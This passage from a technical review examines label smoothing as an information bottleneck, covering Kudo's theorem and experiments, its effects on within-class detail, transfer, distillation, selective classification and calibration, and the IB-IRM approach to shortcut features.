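The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that no training input appears with two different labels. This is true of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not of a medical dataset in which several doctors diagnose the same patient. The second is that the model can output any probabilities for any training image, regardless of its outputs for the others. Large networks come close to this.

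Cross-entropy against a fixed target is lowest when the prediction equals the target. A flexible model can match the smoothed targets of all the training images at once, so at the optimum it assigns probability 1 − α + α/K to the correct class and α/K to each other class. These probabilities depend only on the label, so once the label is known, the image gives no further information about T, and I(X;T) ≤ I(T;Y). T is computed from the image, so it cannot hold more information about the label than about the image, and I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T). The two quantities are therefore equal.

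That puts the output of label smoothing on the rising part of the IB curve, which is a straight line when every image has one label. T equals the label at α = 0, the top of the line, and is purely random at α = 1, where mutual information is zero. Mutual information changes continuously with α, so varying α from 0 to 1 covers every point in between.

The table works this out for ten equally common classes, where the label carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

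| α | Probability of the correct class | Probability of each other class | Bits T holds about the label (and the image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

At α = 0.1, for example, the uncertainty in T is 3.32 bits. Knowing the image reduces it to −0.91 log₂ 0.91 − 9 · 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.72 bits, a difference of 2.60 bits.

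Kudo checked the result on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, with α from 0 to 0.9. On the training images, all the models lay on the curve. Kudo could calculate the information exactly because T takes only as many values as there are classes. This is a practical advantage over VIB, which gives only bounds on the information. Label smoothing also needs no change to the network, but unlike VIB, it cannot compress a layer of the user's choice.

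The proof uses only one fact about label smoothing, which is that the best output depends only on the label. The argument also applies to the confidence penalty, because its loss is strictly convex in the predicted probabilities and so has a single best output for each label.

### When annotators disagree

If an image has several labels, the model's best output is the average of several smoothed targets, and the proof no longer works. Kudo tested this case on CIFAR-10H. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced this dataset, which contains 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 51 per image. Kudo used these images as training data, but instead of training a network, gave each image its own ten adjustable probabilities and optimised them directly for the IB objective. Some of the resulting solutions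 contained more information about the label than label smoothing's best output did, with the same amount of information about the image.

Kudo's likely explanation is that a uniform smoothing distribution ignores which classes resemble each other. A small example shows how this wastes bits. Suppose half the pictures show trucks, a quarter cats and a quarter dogs. Annotators always recognise a truck, but they call a cat a dog, or a dog a cat, 20% of the time. With α = 0.1, label smoothing's best output holds 0.83 bits about the picture but only 0.76 about the label. A representation that records only "truck" or "animal", and is blank for a random 17% of pictures, also holds 0.83 bits about the picture, but it holds 0.83 about the label. Uniform smoothing adds uncertainty to the reliable distinction between trucks and animals as well as to the unreliable one between cats and dogs.

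*Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports a matching pattern inside networks trained on small pictures of clothing. Uniform smoothing placed all classes at equal distances from one another, while hard labels left some closer together than others.

Softened targets that record the similarities between classes may be more useful on unfamiliar data. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H images, once with the full distribution of human answers and once with hard labels. Training on the human answers raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On a set less like the training images, where zebras counted as horses and gazelles as deer, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%. Peterson and colleagues attribute the benefit to the human answers rather than to the softness of the targets.

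### The output and the inside of the network

The theorem is correct, but we can infer little from it about which features a model uses. T is a random draw, whereas people who use classifiers take the most probable class or read the probabilities. In the ten-class example, the draw loses 0.72 bits at α = 0.1. But the correct class has the highest probability for every α below 1, so the full list of probabilities still identifies the label and contains all 3.32 bits.

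This makes label smoothing's optimal output much like the half-blank representation that Kolchinsky and colleagues used to show that optimal compression can be useless. T copies the label with probability 1 − α and is otherwise a random class instead of a blank. Kudo argues that label smoothing avoids trivial solutions because the smoothed target specifies exactly how to compress, and because label smoothing has improved real models where the half-blank representation would be expected to hurt. But the improvement is in networks whose users read the probabilities, so it is no evidence that compressing T caused it.

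The theorem also applies to any function that fits the training labels, including one that uses a shortcut. Suppose a network classifies animals by the ground they stand on, and memorises the tenth of the training pictures in which the ground is misleading. It can match every smoothed target exactly. Its output is then at the same point on the IB curve as that of a network that recognises shapes, and the two losses are equal. The theorem concerns only the training images, so it has no implications for a new picture, such as one of a cow on a beach.

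Kudo also shows that, under the same assumptions, training on hard labels already leads to the top of the line, where T holds everything about the label and nothing else about the image. This is the output that dropping nuisance and redundant features is meant to produce. Smoothing moves the output down the line, where it can only lose information about the label. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a smoothed model to be less sensitive to nuisance or redundant factors than one trained on hard labels.

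Kudo argues for further compression on statistical grounds. Earlier theory bounds the gap between the label information measured on a training set and the true amount, and the bound gets tighter as I(X;T) falls. A representation that keeps less information about the training images may therefore be more informative about the labels of new ones. This could well explain some of the accuracy gains from label smoothing, but the argument applies to new data from the same source, where shortcuts still work.

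Even if the output contains no irrelevant information, earlier layers may also still hold some, because each layer can discard information that the layer before it held. In Kolchinsky and colleagues' MNIST experiment, for example, a network trained without a compression term predicted the training labels almost perfectly, which takes 3.32 bits. Its two-unit hidden layer held about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the image, so most of that information was irrelevant to the label.

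There is still some reason to expect label smoothing to affect the model's internal layers. A model's probabilities depend only on the differences, or margins, between its logits. Under hard labels, two pictures of cows can both be well classified with very different margins. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest at a particular margin, so training pushes every cow picture towards it and penalises any change in margin caused by mirroring. But the penultimate layer often has more dimensions than there are classes, and the final layer can give some of them no weight. Information about mirroring could remain in those dimensions without increasing the loss.

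Kudo cites measurements by Müller and colleagues, who found that label smoothing compresses the penultimate layer and the logits as well as the output. But Kudo concedes that a model could in principle compress its output and still keep redundant information internally, and leaves this gap to future research, suggesting that closing it will require explaining how training proceeds. *Cross Entropy Versus Label Smoothing* (Guo et al., 2025) shows that training with label smoothing should in theory converge faster, but this doesn't establish which features the model keeps.

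Even a direct measurement of low information in a hidden layer would need careful interpretation. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, trained around 500 networks with CEB or with a noisy form of dropout. They asked whether layers that hold little information about the input also group the images of each class tightly together. The relationship was not simple, and it reversed under some training settings. They use a toy model to show that information can be low either because the classes form tight clusters or because noise masks differences that are still there. They didn't test label smoothing, but T clearly loses information in the second way.

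### A digit over a photograph

Kudo's first experiment on the network's internal activations uses Achille and Soatto's Occluded CIFAR, where the nuisance is a handwritten digit placed over each photograph. Kudo trained ResNet-56 networks, with and without label smoothing, to classify the photographs, then trained a second model to identify the digit from the penultimate layer's activations. Kudo also turned off weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, so that it would not obscure the effect of smoothing.

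Across five trials, the probe was much worse at identifying the digit when the network had trained with label smoothing. This is the best evidence in the paper that label smoothing affects more than the output. It is stronger in one respect than Achille and Soatto's original result, because they probed a representation with added random noise, which may have caused some of the information loss. Kudo's networks have no such noise, and the probe uses the same activations as the classifier.

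The probe cannot establish whether the digit information is gone or only harder to read. If smoothing pulls all the pictures of a class towards one point, traces of the digit may survive as very small differences that a probe has trouble learning from. The probe also cannot establish whether the loss is selective, because a network that discarded every difference between two pictures of ships, useful or not, would also discard the digit. A second probe for something useful about the ships would help to distinguish selective loss from general loss.

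The insensitivity did not make the networks noticeably more accurate on the photographs, unlike in Achille and Soatto's experiment. Kudo suggests that the training settings, which were tuned for networks without smoothing and stayed the same for every α, may have masked a benefit. The digits may also have done little harm in the first place, since a nuisance that is equally common in all classes, in both the training and test data, gives a classifier little opportunity to go wrong. Kudo did not test on photographs with a different kind of occlusion, where ignoring the nuisance might have mattered more.

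### A digit among pieces of itself

The second experiment tests redundant factors with Kudo's variant of Cluttered MNIST. Each 60 by 60 pixel image contains one complete handwritten digit and 12 random crops of that same digit. In the standard dataset the clutter comes from other digits, so it is a nuisance. In Kudo's version the clutter is related to the label. For example, a piece of a loop is evidence that the digit is an 8 rather than a 7. But the crops fit the definition of redundant because they come only from the complete digit and add nothing for someone who has seen it.

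Kudo trained ResNet-20 networks with hard labels and with label smoothing (α = 0.1), and compared their Grad-CAM maps. The maps highlighted only the complete digit with label smoothing, but also some of the crops with hard labels. Kudo shows 20 randomly chosen images from each of three training runs, and the pattern holds in all three for every digit except 1. Accuracy was 97.99% with hard labels and 98.05% with smoothing.

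For the digit 1, the hard-label maps tended to cover the whole image, including empty areas, and label smoothing made this more pronounced. Kudo explains that a straight stroke could be a complete 1 or a crop of a 1 or a 7. The network cannot distinguish these cases, so it seems to recognise a 1 by the absence of curves anywhere in the image.

If Kudo is right about this, the exception matters. The crops are redundant only for a viewer who knows which strokes form the complete digit, and a network has to infer that from the pixels. When it can't, the clutter gives it extra information, so a method that keeps whatever predicts the label will keep the clutter too. The rule "no curves anywhere" is also a shortcut, which works because the clutter around a 1 always consists of pieces of a 1. It would probably fail on a 1 surrounded by pieces of an 8, and the maps suggest that label smoothing made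 the network rely on it more.

To test whether label smoothing makes a model ignore the crops, one could train on images made the way Kudo made them, then test on complete digits surrounded by pieces of other digits. If it does, the smoothed model should stay near 98% accuracy on digits other than 1, while the ordinary model should get worse. Kudo did not run this test, although the standard version of Cluttered MNIST has the right kind of clutter. The reported accuracies cannot settle the question because the crops always agreed with the label, so relying on them did not lower a model's accuracy.

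That leaves the saliency maps as the only evidence on redundancy, and they are weak evidence by themselves. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that saliency maps can fail basic sanity checks or change when the input changes slightly, and that maps of the Grad-CAM family can be diffuse or inaccurate. Crowded images pose a more specific problem. Each position in a late layer combines information from a wide area around it, so a bright spot on the complete digit doesn't rule out a contribution from a crop beside it. The consistent difference between the two kinds of training across three runs suggests that label smoothing changed something, but how much less the smoothed model depends on the crops is unknown.

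### Comparison with other bottleneck methods

Kudo ran no other bottleneck method on either dataset and explicitly does not claim that label smoothing is better than the alternatives. These experiments therefore don't show whether label smoothing removes as much of the occluding digit as VIB would in the same network.

Kudo refers instead to the MNIST results of Alemi and colleagues, who compared several methods on the same small network. The test error was 1.38% with ordinary training, 1.40% with label smoothing, 1.36% with the confidence penalty and 1.13% with VIB. VIB's advantage depends on the settings, since Pereyra and colleagues got 1.23% with label smoothing and 1.17% with the confidence penalty. The difference between 1.23% and 1.13% is ten of the 10,000 test images. These are error rates on ordinary test images, so they don't measure whether a model ignores any features.

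Label smoothing and the bottleneck methods differ more clearly under adversarial attack. Fischer and Alemi found that CEB made ImageNet models more robust to such attacks, and Alemi and colleagues found the same for VIB on smaller tasks. Kudo cites earlier work in which label smoothing made models less robust, and leaves the discrepancy as an open question. One possible cause is that VIB and CEB add noise to an internal layer during training, while label smoothing changes only the targets.

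## What label smoothing removes within classes, and what that costs

Kudo's probe experiment left open whether label smoothing removes only irrelevant information. Other studies suggest that smoothing removes much of what distinguishes pictures of the same class from one another, including details that a different task would need.

### Tight clusters

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, explain this with geometry. The final layer has a weight vector w for each class, which acts as a template. Apart from a constant, the logit of a class is the dot product x·w, where x is the picture's activations in the penultimate layer. The squared distance between the two is

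‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·w + ‖w‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is usually nearly the same, so a higher logit corresponds to a shorter distance. The smoothed target gives all the wrong classes the same probability. Training therefore pulls each picture towards the template of its own class and, unlike training with hard labels, keeps it equally far from all the others.

To check this, Müller and colleagues projected the activations for three classes at a time onto the plane through their templates. The clusters were broad with hard labels, but smoothing with α = 0.1 made them tight and put them at the corners of a regular triangle. This happened in three different networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although smoothing changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. In the ImageNet network trained with hard labels, the activations for some poodle pictures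 were closer than others to the cluster for tench, a kind of fish. Smoothing almost erased these differences. The clusters were tightest for training pictures, and in the CIFAR-100 network they spread out again for new pictures.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information was lost. They took 300 training pictures of airplanes and 300 of dogs, randomly cropped and flipped each one several times, and recorded the difference between the airplane and dog logits. This difference would carry log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2 bits if it identified the exact picture, and 1 bit if it revealed only the class. The estimate rose quickly at the start of training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, and settled slightly above 1 bit, so by then the logit difference held little information beyond the label.

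This estimate is better evidence about the network than the theorem on randomly drawn classes, because it uses the logits themselves. It is still rough, because it assumes Gaussian noise, uses five altered copies of each picture, and covers a single number computed from the penultimate layer. The layer's other dimensions may hold more information.

### Smoothed teachers

The lost information matters in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". A teacher might give one dog picture a 5% chance of being a cat and another a 0.1% chance, so the student gets information about each picture that isn't in the label. If training has placed all dog pictures at the same point, the teacher gives them all the same probabilities, and the student learns little more than it would from smoothed labels.

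On MNIST, Müller and colleagues found that a teacher trained on hard labels had 0.67% test error and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Only the first teacher used dropout, so smoothing was not the only difference. A cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. Students trained directly on smoothed labels did worse than students of hard-label teachers, but as well as students of smoothed teachers and sometimes better.

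Later work qualifies this. Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2022), cited in *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that a smoothed teacher can distil well at a low temperature. (The temperature is the number that divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities, and a high one exaggerates differences among the wrong classes.) But in recent comparisons, uniform softening was still a poor substitute for information about individual examples. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that smoothing helped students about as much as distillation did on the full CIFAR datasets, but not when there was less training data. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that, in text classification, adapting the softening of a teacher's outputs to each example's difficulty preserves more useful information than applying the same smoothing to every example.

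### New classes need the missing details

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether the missing details would have been useful for other datasets. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine loss functions. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the penultimate layer's activations to recognise the classes of another dataset.

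They measured how tightly the classes cluster with a class separation index,

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two pictures' activations. R² is 1 if all pictures of a class point in the same direction and 0 if the classes are no tighter than the whole dataset. Label smoothing raised it from 0.349 to 0.420. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

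| Dataset | Hard labels | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (the original task) | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 60.3 | 54.8 |
| Food-101 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Birdsnap | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 92.0 | 92.9 |

Accuracy also fell on an eighth dataset, of flowers. The exception, Pets, supports the explanation because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the new task relies mostly on distinctions the network had already learned. Accuracy fell most on Stanford Cars, which requires distinguishing 196 car models that ImageNet groups into much broader classes.

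The trade-off is clearer with cosine softmax, a different loss whose temperature controls class separation. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation (R²) rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. So the networks lost a lot of information about cars that did not affect ImageNet accuracy.

This transfer test has the same design as Kudo's probe, since both measure how well a second model can read something that the network never had to predict. Failure is called insensitivity to a nuisance when the target is a pasted digit, and poor transfer when it is the model of a car. The two studies used different networks and datasets, but together they suggest that smoothing weakens any information that doesn't help to separate the training classes, whether or not it is a nuisance.

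This is expected, because a feature is a nuisance only relative to a target. In Occluded CIFAR, the digit is a nuisance when classifying the photograph, and vice versa. Training on one task can't reveal which of its nuisances another task will need. But a shortcut does help separate the training classes, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect smoothing to remove it.

### How much is really gone

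Some of the information is probably still present but harder to read. Zhou and colleagues repeated the transfer test from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and got 81.4% accuracy with hard labels and 74.6% with smoothing. When they searched a wider range of settings for the linear classifier, the figures rose to 91.7% and 90.1%, and the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 1.6. A classifier with poorly chosen settings can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a network has discarded, which is also a reason for caution about Kudo's result. Smoothing still lowered accuracy substantially on other datasets, such as from 70.2% to 64.5% on a set of bird species.

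The loss of detail is also confined to the end of the network. Kornblith and colleagues compared layers across networks and found that loss functions made a consistent difference only in about the last third. When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset instead of freezing it, average accuracy was 86.2% with hard labels and 86.3% with label smoothing. Earlier layers evidently keep details that the penultimate layer has lost.

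*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) shows a similar contrast between two layers of one network. In one of its models, the layer with the tighter clusters had a lower error on the training classes (13.6% against 16.4%) but a much higher average error on eight new datasets (84.4% against 57.4%). Discarding detail also had a benefit, because the tighter layer was better at detecting pictures from unfamiliar datasets.

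It may be possible to keep the accuracy gain and lose less detail. Label smoothing adds a term to the ordinary loss, equal to α times the correct class's logit minus the average logit. MaxSup, from Zhou and colleagues, uses the largest logit in place of the correct class's, so the two methods differ only when the model is wrong. In a ResNet-50, MaxSup raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 77.7%, compared with 76.9% for smoothing. The average distance within classes on validation images was 0.331 with hard labels, 0.300 with MaxSup and 0.254 with smoothing. On five of six new datasets, MaxSup transferred worse than hard labels, though usually better than smoothing.

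Zhou and colleagues also show saliency maps of a vision transformer trained with label smoothing, some of which highlight irrelevant objects, such as a pole next to a bird. In Kudo's maps, smoothing instead drew attention away from the clutter. A few maps aren't conclusive, but they suggest that Kudo's finding may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

### The same classes in different pictures

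Most users don't need a model to transfer to new classes. A wildlife survey, for example, may move its cameras but keep the same list of species. Kornblith and colleagues tested this kind of change on several alternative versions of ImageNet and found that smoothing raised accuracy slightly, from 65.0% to 65.7% on newly collected photographs, from 21.8% to 22.5% on sketches, and from 2.7% to 3.8% on ImageNet-A. These gains are about the size of the one on the original test set, so they mostly reflect a better classifier. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Zhou and colleagues found an average error of 35.4% with hard labels and 35.9% with smoothing, a difference well within the variation between their runs.

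### Knowing when to abstain

A classifier can also be useful on unfamiliar data if it withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong. In selective classification, the model makes a prediction only when its confidence, usually the highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of pictures it classifies. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found that label smoothing consistently made selective classification worse, even where it improved overall accuracy. With at most 1% error allowed on the ImageNet pictures they classified, all the paper's smoothed models had close to zero coverage.

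A model that perfectly learned the smoothed targets would replace each true probability p with (1 − α)p + α/K, which lowers high confidences but leaves their order unchanged. But real networks fit some images better than others, so smoothing affects the top logit unevenly.

The gradient of the loss shows how. With hard labels, the gradient for a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the true one. Smoothing changes the target, which adds α times the true probability, minus α/K. For the class that the model predicts, the true probability is the chance that the prediction is right, so the extra downward push on the top logit is

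α · (1 − probability of error) − α/K.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes is equally confident about two pictures, but one prediction has a 95% chance of being right and the other only 40%. With α = 0.1, the downward push on the prediction's score is 0.0949 for the first and 0.0399 for the second, so training lowers the score of the more reliable prediction more. The effect is proportional to α, and Xia and colleagues found that stronger smoothing did more damage.

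It was worse on unfamiliar data. The test mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, and a ResNet-50 classified only the 10% it was most confident about.

| Training | Photographs answered | Wrong | Sketches answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
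| α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

At α = 0.1, the total error among answered pictures was 5.2%, compared with 1.8% for hard labels. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the error on answered sketches rose from 6.3% to 11.9%.

The fix requires no retraining. Xia and colleagues used logit normalisation, a method by Cattelan and Silva. It subtracts the average logit, divides the logits by their p-norm, (Σ|v|^p)^(1/p), and uses the largest result as the confidence. They chose p using a validation set. The predicted class stays the same, so the model keeps any gain in accuracy.

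Normalisation works because, among a smoothed model's predictions with the same top probability, the uneven push tends to leave the wrong ones with a higher top logit. The probabilities don't show this because they depend only on differences between logits. For example, suppose two classes out of 1,000 have logits of 12 and 10, or of 16 and 14, and the rest are at zero. The top probability is about 0.88 in both cases, but with p = 2 the normalised score is 0.77 in the first and 0.75 in the second, so the prediction with higher logits now counts as less confident. Normalisation removed most of the damage in smoothed models and made little difference to models trained with hard labels, where the top logit has no such pattern.

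### Calibration is a different property

These results are compatible with the common finding that smoothing improves calibration. In Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, smoothing cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024. A model that is 80% confident about every picture and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to reject.

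*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) explains the benefit of smoothing by showing that it approximately penalises differences between logits. The paper also argues that smoothing can make a model learn more diverse input features. The measurements on image classifiers suggest the opposite, at least for the penultimate layer.

The calibration benefit is also easy to get without smoothing, by rescaling the logits after training. Müller and colleagues reached a calibration gap of 0.021 on CIFAR-100 this way. In Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet networks, the gap before rescaling was smaller with smoothing than without it (0.016 against 0.073), but after rescaling it was larger (0.044 against 0.027).

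Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on realistic shifts in the images, such as those from new medical scanners or locations. Combining label smoothing with the confidence penalty gave the smallest calibration gap on seven of the eight tasks for models trained from scratch, but neither method was consistently good alone. Once they recalibrated the models after training, no loss function consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Accuracy on the shifted images was similar for all the losses.

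## Adding a bottleneck when data come from several environments

Label smoothing and the bottlenecks described so far treat the training data as one pool. Pooled data can show that cows usually stand on grass, but not that the proportion varies by country. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combined a bottleneck with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which compares environments. They found that the bottleneck helps when the stable features contain all the label information in the input, and IRM helps when they contain only part of it.

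### Comparing environments

The goal is still the lowest error in the worst of all possible environments:

min over f of [ max over e of R^e(f) ],

where R^e(f) is the error of the classifier f in environment e. Minimising the worst error among the training environments is not enough. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that this amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments, so a shortcut that works in all of them survives.

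They illustrate the problem with a small regression, in which X₁ is stable and X₂ is a shortcut:

- X₁ is random with variance σ².
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ².
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y.

| Predict Y from | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1·X₁ | 1·X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.95·X₂ | 0.98·X₂ |
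| Both | 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂ | 0.05·X₁ + 0.95·X₂ |

In training, X₂ predicts Y much better than X₁ does, with an average squared error of about 1, compared with 10 or 20 for X₁. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relies mostly on X₂, and its predictions can be wrong by any amount if something changes X₂ without changing Y. IRM requires a representation for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. Only X₁ meets this requirement, because its coefficient is 1 in both environments.

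Searching over representations while checking the best classifier for each environment is difficult, so most researchers use an approximation called IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, keeps w at 1, and adds a penalty for each environment:

λ · (dR^e/dw at w = 1)².

The derivative is zero if rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in that environment. If a model uses a shortcut that is more reliable in one environment than in another, minimizing the loss requires more confident outputs where the shortcut is more reliable. No single scale minimizes the loss in both environments, so the penalty stays above zero.

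For linear regression with d input dimensions, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM solves the worst-environment problem if there are more than 2d sufficiently varied training environments, but classification turned out to be harder.

### Fully and partly informative features

Ahuja and colleagues call stable features S fully informative if, once S is known, the rest of the input X adds nothing about the label Y in any environment, so that I(Y;X|S) = 0. They call S partly informative if the rest of the input adds something in at least one environment. Two versions of Coloured MNIST, which adds artificial colours to the MNIST digits, show the difference.

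In AC-CMNIST, the original version by Arjovsky and colleagues, the task is to say whether a digit is below 5. A random 25% of the labels are wrong. The colour then follows the recorded label, mistakes included, in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A model that uses only the shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The colour helps to predict which labels are wrong, which the shape can't do, so the shape is partly informative. (AC stands for "anti-causal", because the label determines the colour.)

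In CS-CMNIST, the task is to name the digit, and all the labels are correct. Each digit has its own colour. Every image in one training environment has the colour of its digit. In the other, 90% of the images do and the rest have random colours. In the test environment all the colours are random. The shape settles the label, so it is fully informative and the colour is redundant. (CS stands for "covariate shift", a change in the inputs that leaves the labelling rule alone.)

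In earlier work, IRM did well on AC-CMNIST but no better than cross-entropy training on CS-CMNIST. The CS-CMNIST result matters because most photograph collections resemble that dataset, if Ahuja and colleagues are right that human labels usually depend only on stable features.

### Why IRM can keep the background

The cow-and-camel example shows why IRM fails here. Let s be +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A linear classifier computes the score

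u·s + v·b

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. A cow on grass scores u + v and a cow on sand scores u − v. Both are positive whenever u is larger than the absolute value of v, and the same condition classifies every camel correctly. So there are infinitely many classifiers with no training errors, and nearly all of them use the background.

If the loss counts mistakes, the IRM constraint does not rule out any of these classifiers, even with more environments. A classifier with no errors is already optimal in every environment, whether cows stand on grass 80% or 90% of the time.

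Using the background does no harm as long as the new pictures contain only the backgrounds seen in training. With u = 1 and v = 0.5, a cow on sand scores 0.5, which still gives the correct label. But if a new environment has much brighter sand, with b = −3, the cow scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier labels it a camel.

A bottleneck can distinguish between these classifiers. As in the earlier table, a score that uses both shape and background has an entropy of 1.47 bits and one that uses shape alone has an entropy of 1 bit, so the zero-error score with the lowest entropy ignores the background. (For a score without added noise, entropy equals the information it holds about the input.) The bottleneck penalty has to apply to the score or to an earlier layer, because the predicted class has an entropy of 1 bit for both classifiers.

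### When the bottleneck chooses the shortcut

Ahuja and colleagues also give an example in which using the bottleneck alone leads to the wrong choice of features. Each of two stable features is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, but some of the recorded labels are wrong. A shortcut feature matches the recorded label more often than the true label does. For example, 25% of the recorded labels might be wrong, while the shortcut matches the recorded label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other.

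The bottleneck discards the stable features because the shortcut predicts the recorded label better in training. Over the pooled data, the shortcut carries 0.39 bits about the label, while the answer computed from the two stable features carries 0.19. Storing the shortcut also takes only 1 bit, compared with 2 for both stable features, but this difference is not essential, because a network could compute the answer from the stable features and store only that, which also takes 1 bit.

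IRM correctly favors the stable features over the shortcut here. When the shortcut is 1, the label is 1 with probability 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single set of predicted probabilities is best in both. The stable features give the right label 75% of the time in both environments. This works with cross-entropy because that loss rewards accurate probabilities. If the loss only counted mistakes, copying the shortcut would be the best rule in both environments, and IRM would not rule it out.

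Some data contain both kinds of shortcut. Suppose some animal labels are wrong, the background depends on the animal's shape, and each country's archive adds a watermark that depends on the recorded label. IRM rules out the watermark if its reliability varies between countries, but it allows the background, which adds no information about the label once the shape is known. The bottleneck then removes the background. Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM fails in a general case of this kind with binary features, while IRM combined with the bottleneck succeeds.

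IB-IRM combines an information bottleneck with invariant risk minimization (IRM). It chooses the classifier with the lowest entropy among those that have a low enough training error and satisfy the IRM constraint. IB-ERM does the same without the IRM constraint.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems are about linear models. A straight boundary in the space of stable features determines the label, and then a random fraction q < 1/2 of the labels is flipped. The model observes a linear mixture of the stable features and the shortcuts, and could in principle recover both from it.

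If the stable features in training are bounded and a gap separates the two classes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every environment. Suppose the stable features are hump height and neck length, and the training animals form two separate groups. Many straight lines divide the groups perfectly, but any two of them would classify some possible animal differently, and the training data don't determine which line is right. An algorithm that chose the wrong line would do badly in an environment full of such animals. Linear regression avoids this problem because enough varied data determine the coefficients, and the same coefficients apply outside the training range.

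The theorems therefore need a further assumption, support overlap, which means that the stable features in a new environment take only values that occurred in training, although their frequencies may change. For example, a new country can have many more camels with large humps, but it cannot have animals of a shape that no training picture showed.

Given this overlap, the results for a shortcut depend on its values:

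- If every combination of stable features and shortcut in the new environment also occurred in training, cross-entropy training and IRM both succeed, even if the classifier uses the shortcut.
- If the shortcut can take new values, as with the bright sand, both can fail, because their possible solutions include classifiers that use the shortcut.

IB-ERM and IB-IRM can succeed in the second case if, in training, the shortcut B is a linear function of the stable features Z plus independent, bounded noise W with mean zero. To prove this, suppose that the lowest-entropy classifier uses the shortcut and, for simplicity, that no labels are wrong.

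1. Its score is u·Z + v·B. Since B = A·Z + W in training, the score equals (u + vA)·Z + v·W.
2. The noise term v·W is positive for some pictures and negative for others. The classifier is right for every value of W, so it is still right without this term.
3. Adding independent noise to a score raises its entropy. The score without v·W therefore has a lower entropy and the same error, so the original classifier did not have the lowest entropy after all.

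The noise W is independent of the label, so it is a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense. The bottleneck removes the shortcut because using the shortcut also brings in W. If the background matched the animal perfectly, there would be no noise to remove and the argument would not apply.

The table shows which methods provably succeed in the two main cases. The proof for the second case applies to linear regression with more than 2d training environments.

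| Stable features | Ordinary training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative (classification) | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Partly informative (regression) | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows which case applies, since it is the only method that succeeds in both.

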